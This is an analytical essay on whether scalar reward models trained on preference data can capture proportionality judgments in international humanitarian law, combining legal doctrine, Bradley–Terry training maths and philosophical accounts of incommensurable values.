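# Can Learned Reward Models Represent Judgments That Experts Treat as Incommensurable? The Case of Proportionality in War

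## The proportionality rule and how a reward model learns

The proportionality rule is part of international humanitarian law, the law that governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. It forbids an attack on a military target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. A reward model is a machine-learning model trained on human judgments to score options, usually with one number each. Developers use these scores to steer other models toward behaviour that people prefer.

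Proportionality judgments are difficult for a reward model to represent because they weigh civilian harm against military advantage, which come in different units. Civilian harm consists of deaths, injuries and wrecked buildings, while military advantage consists of gains such as a disrupted command or a captured crossroads. Many experts hold that the two are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common unit and no fixed exchange rate. Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, uses that word but points out that commanders make the judgment constantly, so it cannot be impossible. A reward model's single score puts harm and advantage on one scale. The model might learn an unstated exchange rate from enough examples if the experts' choices follow one, but otherwise its score will have a precision that their judgments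 never had.

### What the rule forbids

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the rule. It prohibits an attack when the expected civilian deaths, civilian injuries and damage to civilian property, alone or in combination, "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 repeats the formula twice, once as a duty to refrain from launching such an attack and once as a duty to cancel or suspend it if it later becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. The rule also binds states outside the treaty. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, in a study of customary law for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), found that state practice had made it custom in both international and non-international conflicts. The rule applies only to harm that is incidental to an attack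 on a military objective. Other rules ban attacks aimed at civilians, whatever the military advantage.

The words "expected" and "anticipated" make the rule forward-looking, so whether an attack complies depends on what the people who planned and approved it expected at the time. According to the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson*, a survey of proportionality from West Point's centre for the law of war, the actual consequences matter only as evidence of what those people believed or should have believed. The usual standard is what a reasonable military commander would have decided on the information then available. So the number of people an attack killed does not by itself determine whether it was lawful.

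Gillard separates whether a harm is foreseeable from how likely it is. Anyone who uses cluster munitions can foresee that some unexploded bomblets will injure civilians later, but the likelihood depends on the failure rate and on where the bomblets fall. Foreseeability determines whether the harm counts, and likelihood affects how much weight it gets. The harm may also be indirect, as when damage to a power station stops water purification and disease follows. The treaty requires the advantage to be "direct" but sets no such condition for the harm.

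The comparison concerns one attack, which can include several strikes. Gillard gives the example of a group of anti-aircraft sites where destroying one achieves little unless the others are destroyed too. Both the harm and the advantage must then be counted across the whole group. Similarly, a diversionary raid gets its value from the landing it helps to conceal. But the Lieber Institute finds no basis in present law for weighing the total civilian harm of a campaign against the campaign's strategic aims.

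That leaves "excessive", which is neither a ban on all civilian harm nor a ceiling on the number of dead. An attack that would kill six combatants and seven civilians is not unlawful on that count alone, to take the Lieber Institute's example. Killing the commander of a major enemy unit could justify considerable civilian harm, and killing a few soldiers far from the front might justify none. It is less clear how lopsided the comparison has to be. The Lieber Institute adopts the phrase "significant imbalance" from a manual on air and missile warfare that a Harvard University research programme produced, whereas Gillard sees no indication that the imbalance must be significant. (The stricter phrase "clearly excessive" belongs to criminal law.)

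There is little dispute about extreme cases. Gillard gives two examples from military manuals. Bombing a lone fuel tanker in the middle of a densely populated city would be excessive, but an air strike on an ammunition depot with a farmer ploughing beside it would not. Between these extremes, belligerents have fairly broad discretion if they gather the information they should and judge reasonably and in good faith.

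Some armies have standing orders that require a higher commander to approve an attack if expected civilian casualties exceed a set number. *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, by Gisel, reports that experts described such orders at a 2016 meeting in Quebec of about 20 military, academic and government experts. In recent conflicts that number has fallen from double digits to single digits and sometimes to zero. It is not the legal limit, because harm above it may still be plainly proportionate if the advantage is large enough.

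### Estimating and weighing

A proportionality assessment involves two different tasks. The first is to estimate the attack's effects, which depend on how many people will be in the building at that hour, how far the blast will reach, and whether the enemy can replace the commander. The second is to decide whether the expected harm is too great for the expected advantage.

Technologically advanced armies have good tools for part of the first task. Collateral damage estimation uses the munition, the location, the time of day and how crowded the area is to estimate the incidental harm. Gisel reports that commanders understand this "is not a proportionality assessment". Gillard agrees that such methods leave open whether the harm is excessive, and that no mechanical formula can settle that question.

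Events can also prove an estimate wrong. One of the experts in Quebec argued that planners should change their expectations for later attacks if damage assessments keep differing from what they expected. Weighing can't be checked this way, because no count of the dead can show afterwards that four deaths were too many for a bridge. The experts also discussed an attack expected to kill Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State group, two junior commanders and about 15 civilians, destroy the house they were in, and damage a nearby school. The scenario supplied all the estimates, but the expert who raised it still saw no clear answer. Most of the others thought the law could operate with that much latitude.

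The tasks overlap somewhat, because putting values on the estimates before comparing them already takes judgment. The Quebec experts generally held that all civilian lives count equally, but they gave a school more weight than a shop, and they agreed that destroying the same tank could be worth more in one conflict than in another. Two officers may therefore reach different verdicts because they foresee different things, value the same things differently, or set different thresholds for excessive harm, and a record of final verdicts doesn't separate these causes. To study weighing alone, a researcher has to give every judge the same estimates.

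### How a reward model is trained

At first sight, preference learning seems well suited to this kind of weighing. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert explains that the method emerged for domains where a reward function is hard to write down. People who cannot state a formula for a good answer can often say which of two answers is better.

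Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the accompanying course, goes through the steps. A person sees a prompt with two responses and picks one, which gives a pair: the chosen response and the rejected one. Engineers take a language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number, r, for each response. To connect these numbers to the human choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each option a positive "strength" and takes the chance that an option wins to be its share of the two strengths combined. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score gives

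P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The formula uses only the gap between the two options' scores. If the scores are equal, the judge has a 50% chance of choosing each one. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is −log P(chosen over rejected). The penalty is about 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2 points and about 2.13 if it trails by 2, so the pairs that the model gets wrong have the most influence on training. Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry model a useful approximation rather than a law of nature.

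The scores then become a target. Engineers train another model, the policy, to produce responses that maximise

average score − β × (distance from the original model)

where the distance is a standard statistical measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets how strongly the policy is held near its starting point. This step can turn a narrow lead into a firm habit. At the optimum, a score gap of d multiplies the original model's odds of giving the better-scored response by exp(d/β). Suppose that the original model was indifferent between two responses, that their scores differ by 0.2, and that β is 0.05. The reward model predicts that 55% of judges would pick the leading response, and the optimised policy produces it about 98% of the time.

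What a reward model learns depends heavily on what the judges could record. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert compares a five-point scale that has a "tie" in the middle with an eight-point scale that forces judges to favor one option. He notes that in practice almost everyone reduces the data to chosen and rejected. A judge who thinks that two options cannot be ranked has no way to report this, since even "tie" would mean that the options are about equally good.

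The theoretical case for using one number goes back to a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, a single utility function can represent them. One axiom, completeness, requires that of any two options, either one is better or they are equal. Lambert thinks that essentially none of the axioms hold for the preferences people express in this kind of training, mainly because they drift, depend on framing and have many dimensions. For proportionality, completeness is the axiom most directly in doubt.

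### From a ranking to a verdict

Take three invented attacks, A, B and C, with slightly improved versions of the first two:

| Attack | Expected civilian deaths | Advantage score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 |
| A+ | 3 | 2 |
| B | 12 | 5 |
| B+ | 11 | 5 |
| C | 12 | 2 |

The advantage score is a big assumption. Gisel reports that some armies use matrices with figures for both harm and advantage, but Gillard denies that either can be quantified with mathematical precision, and a score of 5 does not necessarily represent two and a half times the advantage of a 2. The column of deaths is also a simplification, because it omits injuries and property damage, and an expected 4 could mean four nearly certain deaths or a one-in-ten chance of forty. These simplifications all make the reward model's task easier, since they treat harm and advantage as already estimated and leave only the weighing.

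Some of the comparisons need no weighing. A is better than C because it offers the same advantage for eight fewer deaths, and B is better than C because it offers more advantage for the same deaths. Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I requires the first kind of ranking, since an attacker who can choose between several targets of similar military advantage must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. The hard comparison is between A and B, because B brings three more points of advantage but also eight more deaths.

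Even if a model ranked all of these attacks exactly as the experts do, its ranking would not settle the legal question of whether a given attack is unlawful. Suppose a judge follows a simple rule that harm is excessive above 2.2 deaths per point of advantage. The limit is 4.4 deaths for A and 11 for B, so A is lawful and B is not. A second judge allows 2.5 deaths per point, which gives limits of 5 and 12.5, so both attacks are lawful. If each judge ranks the attacks by how far they fall below or above the limit, both put A first, B second and C last, even though they disagree about whether B violates the law of war.

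No particular Bradley–Terry score can mark the point where harm becomes excessive, because adding 100 to every score leaves all the predicted choices the same.

One way to get a yes-or-no answer is to make "refrain" an option. The judge sees a single attack in its circumstances and chooses between "attack" and "refrain", and the model scores both. If r(attack) is higher than r(refrain), the output is yes. The score for refraining serves as the zero that the scale otherwise lacks, but it has to be set separately for each situation, because leaving a rocket battery alone is not the same as leaving an empty barracks alone.

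The model can track the law only if the judges answer the legal question. Armies often hold back from attacks that the law would allow. During its campaign in Libya, NATO applied a policy of zero expected civilian deaths or injuries and stressed that this went beyond its legal obligations. Gillard does not treat such practice as evidence of how belligerents interpret the rule. A model trained on logs of approved and cancelled strikes would learn a mix of law, policy and caution. It would be better to ask each judge whether the expected harm would be excessive, and to record "refrain" when the answer is yes. Even then, the model's output switches at the point where it predicts that the judges would split evenly, and the rule does not make a bare majority the test. The disagreement over "significant imbalance" is partly about where that point should be.

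As a side effect, the formula also predicts how judges would choose between attacks that nobody has asked them to compare. Suppose A and B are two ways of attacking in the same situation, so that refraining is the same option for both, and that 70% of judges would approve A while 60% would approve B. If the score for refraining is set at zero, the best-fitting scores are about 0.85 for A and 0.41 for B. The formula then predicts that 61% of judges would choose A over B.

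## What incommensurability means and how it is tested

Calling civilian harm and military advantage incommensurable can mean that the two values have no common unit and no fixed exchange rate. It can also mean that two particular attacks are unranked: neither is better, and they are not equally good either. The second claim is the more serious problem for a scalar reward model, because the model's scores always put one option ahead or make the two equal.

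According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Ruth Chang reserves "incommensurable" for the lack of a cardinal scale, one that gives the size of a difference, while Joseph Raz, whose work in the 1980s shaped the modern debate, uses it for options that cannot be ranked against each other. Gillard uses the word but thinks the judgment possible, a position that requires only that the values lack a cardinal scale.

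### No common unit does not mean no ranking

The idea comes from Greek geometry. The diagonal of a square is longer than its side, but no ratio of whole numbers expresses exactly how much longer. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Incommensurable Values* (2007) makes the same point about values: one thing can be better than another even if nobody can measure by how much.

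If an attack would destroy one empty truck and kill 200 civilians, refraining is plainly better. A judge can see this without a unit of military advantage or an exchange rate between trucks and lives, because no reasonable rate would come close to 200 lives for a truck. The same reasoning applies to the extreme cases in the military manuals, such as the fuel tanker in a crowded city.

Two values can lack an exchange rate even when every pair of options can be ranked. James Griffin describes "trumping", where any amount of one value, however small, outranks any amount of another. If civilian life trumped military advantage, the attack with fewer expected deaths would always be better, and advantage would matter only as a tie-breaker. The law of war is different because it permits some incidental deaths. David Wiggins describes a milder possibility, in which two values have no general rate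 of exchange but a judge can still rank options case by case. The Quebec experts' view that the same tank can be worth more in one conflict than in another fits that description.

Two options that can't be ranked against each other can't share a common scale of overall value, because their positions on that scale would rank them.

Reiff (2014), in *Incommensurability and moral value*, rejects the distinction and holds that incommensurable values cannot be compared. He also warns that counterexamples alone can't defeat a conceptual argument like his. Still, anyone who agrees with him has to explain the easy verdict in the truck case, either by finding a hidden common scale behind it or by denying that it compares the two values.

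A comparison also needs a specified respect, which Chang calls a "covering consideration". Two careers may be easy to rank by financial security but impossible to rank by the sense of purpose they bring. An officer who is asked only "Which attack is better?" doesn't know whether to compare military usefulness, legality or moral harm, and may decline to answer for that reason alone. Such a refusal is evidence that the question was too vague, and doesn't show that the attacks can't be ranked.

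### The small-improvement argument

An expert who finds neither of two attacks better might just mean that they are equally good. Raz's way of ruling this out is the small-improvement argument, and his example is a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Chang's version, as Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl reconstruct it in *The case for comparability* (2023), has three premises:

1. Neither the musical career nor the legal career is better than the other.
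2. The musical career with ten dollars more in salary is better than the same career without it.
3. The musical career with the extra ten dollars is still not better than the legal career.

It follows that the two original careers are not equally good. Suppose they were, so that each is at least as good as the other. The better-paid musical career is better than the original one, which is at least as good as the legal career, so by transitivity the better-paid one is at least as good as the legal career. By premise 3, it is not better, so the legal career must be at least as good as the better-paid musical one. Since the original musical career is at least as good as the legal career, by transitivity it is also at least as good as its better-paid version, which contradicts premise 2.

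The argument therefore uses transitivity twice. It fails if "better than" is not always transitive, as the philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin claim, but most people in this debate accept transitivity. Premise 2 is hard to dispute. In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz defend the general principle behind it, which they call Strong Pareto. On this principle, an option that matches or beats its rival on every dimension, and beats it on at least one, is better overall. Premises 1 and 3 are judgments about a hard comparison, and most of the disagreement is over how to interpret them.

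Ronald de Sousa applied a version of the argument to preferences in 1974, before Raz, to challenge the completeness axiom of expected utility theory.

It also gives a practical test. In the invented attacks of the previous section, A has 4 expected deaths and an advantage score of 2, B has 12 and 5, and A+ is the same as A but with one fewer expected death. Suppose an expert judges that neither A nor B is better, and that A+ is not better than B either. If those judgments are correct, A and B are not tied, because if they were, one fewer expected death would make A+ better than B.

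The test can provide evidence that two options are incommensurable, but it can't rule this out. If A+ beats B, the original pair may have been equal, or they may have been unranked but so close that one life was enough to settle the comparison. An expert may also fail to notice a very small improvement. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* discusses a challenge to the small-improvement argument and then turns to variations with huge improvements, which look more promising. If even a large improvement doesn't change an expert's judgment, inattention is a less likely explanation.

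### No comparison, or a fourth kind

Raz accepts all three premises and concludes that the careers are incomparable: neither is better, they are not equal, and no other comparison holds between them. One reason to accept this view is that such choices often remain hard even with full information. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in the Second World War who had to choose between joining the Free French in England and staying at home with his mother. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, a 2022 collection of papers, point out that further study or expert advice would not tell him whether patriotic duties are more important than filial ones. The al-Baghdadi scenario was hard in the same way.

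Raz also thinks that some relationships depend on refusing to compare them with money. In his view, someone who would name a price for leaving a spouse for a month is not capable of companionship, though they have not acted against reason. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on the social conventions a person takes part in.

In her doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, Chang (1997) argues that no bearers of value are incomparable. She later supported this with her main objection to incomparability, the chaining argument. Mozart is clearly more creative than some very bad sculptor, so the two are comparable. Now imagine a series of slightly better sculptors that ends with Michelangelo. Chang's premise is that when two comparable items are very different in value, a small change along one dimension can't make them incomparable. So every sculptor in the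 series is comparable to Mozart, including Michelangelo. Yet neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, and they are creative in such different ways that they can't be exactly equal either. Chang concludes that a fourth relation, parity, holds between them.

A similar series leads from attack C, with 12 deaths and an advantage of 2, to attack A. C is clearly worse than B. Take away one expected death at a time, and after eight steps C has become A. If no single step can destroy comparability, A and B are comparable. (Two air strikes may not be different enough for Chang's premise to cover them.)

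Chang's argument looks like the ancient paradox of the heap, a suspicion Luke Elson raised in a 2014 paper. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains leaves only one. If comparability fades gradually, Chang's premise can be false even though nobody can identify the step where it fails.

Parfit similarly held that some comparisons are inherently imprecise. He insisted that the imprecision does not come from vague concepts or lack of knowledge, and that someone who knew all the facts would still find it. The next two accounts are incompatible with this claim about its source.

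### Vague words

John Broome thinks that "better than" is vague, in the way that "bald" is. Some men are clearly bald, some clearly aren't, and for others it is neither true nor false that they are bald. Likewise, it may be neither true nor false that the legal career is better than the musical one. On this view, premises 1 and 3 of the small-improvement argument are not true. They seem true only because people mistake "not definitely better" for "not better".

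This account is economical because everyone already accepts that evaluative words are vague. If vagueness explains the hard cases, there is no need for a fourth relation or a gap in value. Broome goes further and argues that vagueness excludes incomparability. He compares the musical career with a series of legal careers that runs from clearly worse to clearly better. The series has a zone in between where neither career is clearly better. Raz and Chang believe that within this zone it is plainly false that either career is better.

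Broome's argument rests on his collapsing principle, which says that if it is false that Y is better than X, and not false that X is better than Y, then X is better than Y. Suppose a legal career is near the upper edge of the zone, where it is unclear whether it is better than the musical career. It is false that the musical career is better, and not false that the legal career is better. The principle then implies that the legal career is better, which contradicts the assumption that this was unclear. So a zone where it is false that either career is better can't have a vague boundary. Since "better than" is obviously vague, Broome concludes that the whole zone is vague.

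Dorr and colleagues, who favour the vagueness diagnosis, give a counterexample to the principle. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is certainly not heavier than the statue, and it is not definitely false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. The principle then implies that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. By the same reasoning, the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. Both can be true only if part of the crown belongs to the statue and part does not, which is absurd. Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, also finds the principle dubious and the argument unconvincing. Other philosophers have tried to repair the principle. These objections do not affect the economical version of the account,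 which does not rely on the principle.

Chang's objection applies to that version as well. She thinks that borderline cases permit an arbitrary decision, so anyone may call the man bald or not, and nothing is left to settle. But in a hard comparison, she thinks, a question remains even after all the acceptable ways of drawing the line have been identified, and people who answer it differently really disagree. Proportionality seems to support her, since two officers who disagree about whether an attack was proportionate don't think they are choosing between two uses of a word.

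Dorr and colleagues reply with a long series of gradually improving careers that alternate between two kinds, each hard to rank against the next. People are also reluctant to say of any neighbouring pair that one is a good career and the other isn't. But if no neighbouring pair differs in this way, the last career can't be good unless the first is. This problem is typical of vague words, and disagreeing about where "good" begins seems no less substantive than disagreeing about which career is better. The reply weakens Chang's contrast, though mainly by showing that disputes over vague words can be serious too.

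### Ignorance of a precise fact

On the epistemic account, one option is better or the two are equal, but the expert doesn't know which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2022 paper by Forrester for this view. Its major strength is that it leaves the logic of "better" unchanged. Suppose the correct exchange rate is 2.8 deaths per point of advantage. B offers three more points than A, which justify up to 8.4 extra deaths. B causes 8 more deaths than A, so B is better than A. It causes 9 more than A+, so A+ is better than B. Premises 1 and 3 are then both false, but an expert who can't tell a rate of 2.8 from 2.5 or 3.1 will report "I cannot rank these" for both pairs.

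One objection is that nothing seems to make 2.8 the correct rate. Surveillance could help an expert who doesn't know how many people are in a building, but it is hard to imagine what could reveal the exchange rate. Defenders can answer that every vague word raises the same puzzle. If every man is either bald or not bald, then one hair makes the difference somewhere, although nobody could discover where. This comparison makes the account less strange, but it does not explain how usage or morality could have fixed such an exact number.

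### Several permissible orderings

*Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (Hájek and Rabinowicz, 2021) compares options using permissible preference orderings, meaning those a person may reasonably have. One option is better than another if every permissible ordering ranks it above the other. Two options are equally good if every permissible ordering ranks them equally. If the permissible orderings disagree, the options are unranked. They typically disagree because there are several admissible ways to weigh the relevant criteria against each other.

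For the attacks, each admissible exchange rate gives one ordering. Suppose that every rate from 2 to 4 deaths per point is admissible:

| Comparison | Rates at which the first attack is better | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | below 2.67 | unranked |
| A+ against B | below 3 | unranked |
| B against C | all | B is better |

The small-improvement argument is sound here, and transitivity holds because each ordering is transitive. The set of admissible rates also determines how large an improvement the test can use. If only rates from 2.5 to 2.9 were admissible, A and B would still be unranked, but A+ would rank above B at every rate. A test whose smallest improvement is one whole life would then not detect the lack of ranking between A and B.

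Another attraction of this account is that it allows degrees of incommensurability. It is hard to say whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius, but the comparison gets easier if Bach is replaced with Chopin, then Schumann, then Salieri. Hájek and Rabinowicz, who give this example, measure the difference by the share of permissible orderings that favour one side, and call an option "almost better" when that share is close to 1. If the rates from 2 to 4 all count equally, A is ahead of B at a third of them and A+ is ahead of B at half. These fractions look like the choice probabilities of a Bradley–Terry model, but they are shares of the rankings that a reasonable person may hold, whether or not anyone holds them.

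"Almost better" is not transitive. If 100 options are arranged in a circle, and each of 100 permissible orderings starts from a different option and runs once around, then every option ranks above the next in 99 of the orderings. Each option is therefore almost better than the next, all the way around the circle. Hájek and Rabinowicz use this non-transitivity to resist an argument in population ethics that a huge population of barely worthwhile lives is better than a smaller one of excellent lives. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, call the proposal a step forward but argue that it avoids that conclusion only by accepting serious drawbacks.

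Dorr and colleagues object to the kind of definition on which the account rests. Ordinarily, if B is at least as good as A and A is not at least as good as B, then B is better. If the admissible rates run from exactly 8/3 to 4, the two attacks are equal at 8/3 and B is better at every higher rate. Every ordering then makes B at least as good as A, and not every ordering makes A at least as good as B. Yet B doesn't count as better, because one ordering ranks them equal. Rabinowicz seems willing to accept this. It matters little in practice, since it happens only when a limit of the range falls exactly on the point of equality.

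A more practical difficulty is deciding where the range ends. If a rate of 4 is admissible and 4.01 isn't, the account has moved the precision from the exchange rate to the boundary of the range. If the boundary is vague, the account must include vagueness as well as a range of rates.

### The case for full comparability

Dorr and colleagues argue that if two things can both be assessed in some respect, they are ranked in that respect. Their evidence is how people reason with comparatives. For example, anyone would infer from "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" that Kyle's paper is better. If the papers could be unranked, this inference would be invalid, because Taylor's paper could fail to be as good as Kyle's without Kyle's being better. Someone who has no idea whether the papers are comparable can also naturally say "Even if Taylor's paper is better than Kyle's, she will only get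 an A−". That would be odd if such sentences assumed that the papers are comparable, as a defender of unranked options might reply.

Their other main argument uses a principle they call Strong Monotonicity, on which X is better than Y if X is good and Y is not. Suppose that a musical career and a slightly better-paid version of it are both unranked against some legal career. Then the same should hold at every salary, so a chain of unranked pairs will connect terrible careers to excellent ones. By Strong Monotonicity, no unranked pair can contain one good career and one that isn't good, so either every career in the chain is good or none is, which is absurd. Believers in unranked options could reply that the chain breaks exactly where "good" begins. But "very good" and "extremely good" would then force further breaks, and nothing about the careers explains why they should stop being hard to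 weigh against each other at those points.

*In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg, 2025) replies to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and defends the possibility of incomparable options. The law of war shows one way to resist Strong Monotonicity. The corresponding inference there would be "this attack is excessive and that one isn't, so this one is more excessive".

Attack D causes 9 deaths for an advantage of 2, and attack E causes 19 deaths for an advantage of 5. The admissible rates again run from 2 to 4. D is over the limit at every rate, while E is over it at a rate of 2 and under it at a rate of 4. If an attack is excessive only when it is over the limit at every rate, and otherwise not excessive, then D is excessive and E is not. But we can't infer that D is more excessive than E at every rate, because at a rate of 2, D exceeds its limit by 5 deaths and E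 by 9. The inference succeeds if an attack must be within the limit at every rate to count as "not excessive", but then E is neither excessive nor not excessive, which is close to what someone who believes in vagueness would say about it. The dispute over Strong Monotonicity is therefore partly about how to describe attacks that are over the limit at some admissible rates but not others.

Donald Regan argues for full comparability from a theory of value. He holds that for any two sufficiently well-specified items, either one is better or they are precisely equal in intrinsic value, using "good" in the sense of the philosopher G. E. Moore. His view is associated with value monism, the idea that there is ultimately one kind of value. Chang replies that monism doesn't guarantee comparability, because even a single value can have qualitative as well as quantitative aspects.

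Dorr and colleagues still have to explain why the small-improvement argument is so persuasive. They note that its defenders tend to hedge, for instance saying that there are "no precise truths" about a comparison, as one would expect in borderline cases. They also suggest that the standard for "equally good" shifts during the argument, from rough to exact, once someone mentions a small difference. The head of a hiring committee can say that two candidates have equally good CVs, and it would be silly to object that one more semester of teaching would have broken the tie.

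Dorr and colleagues' evidence from language is directly relevant to labelling, because experts answer questions in ordinary language. But the inference about the two papers seems most secure when the papers are similar, and it is less clear that anyone would trust it when comparing Mozart with Michelangelo. Dorr and colleagues would answer that transitivity rests on the same kind of evidence, so a critic needs a reason for accepting transitivity but not this inference.

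### Recording "I cannot rank these"

Suppose an expert says "I cannot rank these" when comparing A with B, and again when comparing A+ with B. That statement means different things under the different accounts, which also differ on what to make of a colleague who says that A is better.

| Account | What the expert has reported | The colleague who says "A is better" |
|---|---|---|
| Incomparability | A fact about value: no comparison holds | Is wrong |
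| Parity | A fact about value: a fourth relation holds | Is wrong |
| Vagueness | A fact about language: "better" has no definite answer here | Is neither definitely right nor definitely wrong |
| Ignorance | A fact about knowledge: the expert can't find the ranking | May be right, though perhaps nobody can tell |
| Permissible orderings | A fact about permission: reasonable rankings differ | May prefer A, but is wrong to call it better |

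Dorr and colleagues would classify the statement under vagueness. If the expert doesn't know the correct exchange rate, the researcher has reason to collect more answers, because many imperfect judgments might together point to it. If the expert is right that A and B are incomparable or on a par, more answers can't reveal which attack is better, and replacing the statement with a guess would put a false comparison into the data. On the permissible-orderings account, one would expect reasonable experts to give a spread of answers, and averaging those answers would produce an exchange rate that none of the experts has to accept.

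The small-improvement test can't identify the right account, because the expert could give the same answer twice under any of them. A researcher can learn more by asking whether a colleague who ranked A first would be making a mistake. "No, I could see someone going that way" suggests permission or vagueness, while "One of us must be wrong, but I don't know who" suggests ignorance. Neither answer proves that the expert's theory of value is right, but a researcher who records it at least knows what the expert meant.

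## Whether civilian harm and military advantage share a common measure

Most lawyers who write about the proportionality rule hold that civilian harm and military advantage have no common measure, so an expert might be unable to rank two attacks even with complete information. Some moral theorists disagree. They think military advantage matters only because of the harm it prevents, so a proportionality judgment compares lives with lives. On this view, an expert who can't rank two attacks may just lack information about future deaths.

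### Unlike quantities

The lawyers' argument that civilian harm and military advantage share no common measure has three premises: the two differ in kind, the value of an advantage depends on the war in which an army gains it, and no exchange rate between harm and advantage has any authority.

Hardly anyone disputes that civilian harm and military advantage differ in kind. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, quoted by Gisel, described the comparison as one between "unlike quantities and values", and the US Department of Defense uses much the same words in its Law of War Manual. Noll's *Analogy at War* (2013) traces the objection to Poland and Syria, which raised it during the negotiation of Additional Protocol I. But a difference in kind doesn't by itself prove that two things lack a common measure, since bread and bus rides also differ in kind and prices still put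 them on one scale.

The Quebec experts discussed an enemy commander travelling in a taxi with its driver and four other civilians. In a conventional war, killing him might bring enough advantage to justify the civilian deaths. In a counter-insurgency, one expert thought the same strike could be disproportionate because it might hurt the attacker's own cause. The five civilian lives count the same in both wars, but the military advantage differs, so no fixed number of lives can correspond to a commander. There could still be a fixed rate between lives and advantage, applied once someone has estimated the advantage.

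Noll doubts that armies can estimate the military advantage of an attack at all. He cites two insiders, Jonathan Schroden and Stephen Downes-Martin, who found that the US military's methods for judging its progress in Afghanistan were badly broken. Downes-Martin's list of faults includes "junk arithmetic" and the collection of far too many metrics. Noll argues that an army that can't tell whether it is winning can't tell how much a given attack contributes to winning. This is a serious problem for attacks meant to wear down an insurgency, but it matters less when an army destroys a rocket battery that is firing at its troops. In both cases the problem is how to measure advantage, and better measurement would not determine how many lives the advantage is worth.

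Noll's argument depends mostly on the third premise. He argues that any comparison needs a third element to which both sides relate, as comparing two weights requires a scale, and that the treaty supplies none. He finds that legal writers admit this but proceed anyway. Michael Schmitt, a leading American scholar of the law of war, calls the standard "highly subjective" and then comments at length on how to apply it. Joseph Holland, a legal officer at NATO's military headquarters, wrote that commanders will never have a "proportionometer". Noll complains that such writers reject numbers without offering another method, which leaves only the commander's intuition.

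Noll looks for the missing third element in medieval theology, where two things can be comparable because each stands in a similar relation to something else. He tentatively proposes that an attack becomes disproportionate when it destroys the enemy people's capacity to form a political will and act on it. Annihilating a state would be disproportionate under this test, but it is hard to see how the test could help a commander decide whether four deaths are too many for destroying a bridge. His premise that comparison requires a third element is also too strong if that element has to be a unit, since nobody needs a unit to see that 200 deaths are too many for destroying an empty truck.

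The legal scholar Samuel Estreicher tries to avoid the comparison. In his reading, which Noll reports and rejects, the proportionality rule only forbids using more force than a military objective requires. Any number of civilian deaths would then be lawful if the objective required them. McMahan, in *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, explains the mistake, which is to confuse necessity with proportionality. Necessity compares an attack with other ways of reaching the same goal, while proportionality compares the good the attack does with the harm. Using a smaller bomb that destroys the same depot may satisfy necessity even if the harm is still disproportionate.

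### Lives against lives

The opposing argument runs as follows:

1. Military advantage has no value of its own, and matters only because of the harm it prevents.
2. The relevant harm is death and injury among the attacker's soldiers and civilians.
3. Deaths and injuries prevented are comparable with deaths and injuries inflicted.

If all three premises are true, the two sides of the rule share a measure.

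Haque (2015), in *A Theory of Jus in Bello Proportionality*, defends an account of this kind. (*Jus in bello* is the law on how a war may be fought.) On this account, an attack that harms civilians is proportionate only if it spares the attacker's own soldiers or civilians substantially more harm later in the conflict than it inflicts on civilians. Haque stresses that this test compares losses only with losses and applies equally to both sides, whoever started the war. One of the Quebec experts similarly said that when an attack is meant to stop an enemy attack on civilians, the problem of comparing unlike things disappears, because civilian lives are at stake on both sides of the comparison. Gisel adds that the question of how to balance those lives remains.

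The word "substantially" in Haque's account reflects a common moral view, set out by McMahan, that the constraint against harming people is stronger than the constraint against letting them suffer the same harm. To justify harming an innocent person as a side effect, the harm prevented must therefore be much greater than the harm inflicted. Reasonable people could disagree about how much greater, even when both harms are counted in deaths. Suppose an attack would kill 4 civilians and prevent 12 deaths. If the harm prevented must be at least double the harm inflicted, the attack needs to prevent 8 deaths, and it meets this requirement. If it must be at least five times as great, the attack needs to prevent 20 deaths, and it does not.

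Daniel Reisner, who led the Israeli military's international law department, described a 2002 meeting at which staff wrote down how many Palestinian bachelors aged 18 to 45 could die in order to stop an attacker who was certain to kill one Israeli man of the same age. As Noll recounts, the answers ranged from zero to "as many as needed". Reisner's own answer was two, and eight didn't seem right to him. Younger people tended to give higher numbers, and the answers also varied with political outlook. On Haque's account, only zero is acceptable, because saving one life doesn't prevent substantially more harm than killing one bystander causes. The exercise compared lives with lives, matched by age and sex, and the lawyers still didn't agree on how many deaths were acceptable.

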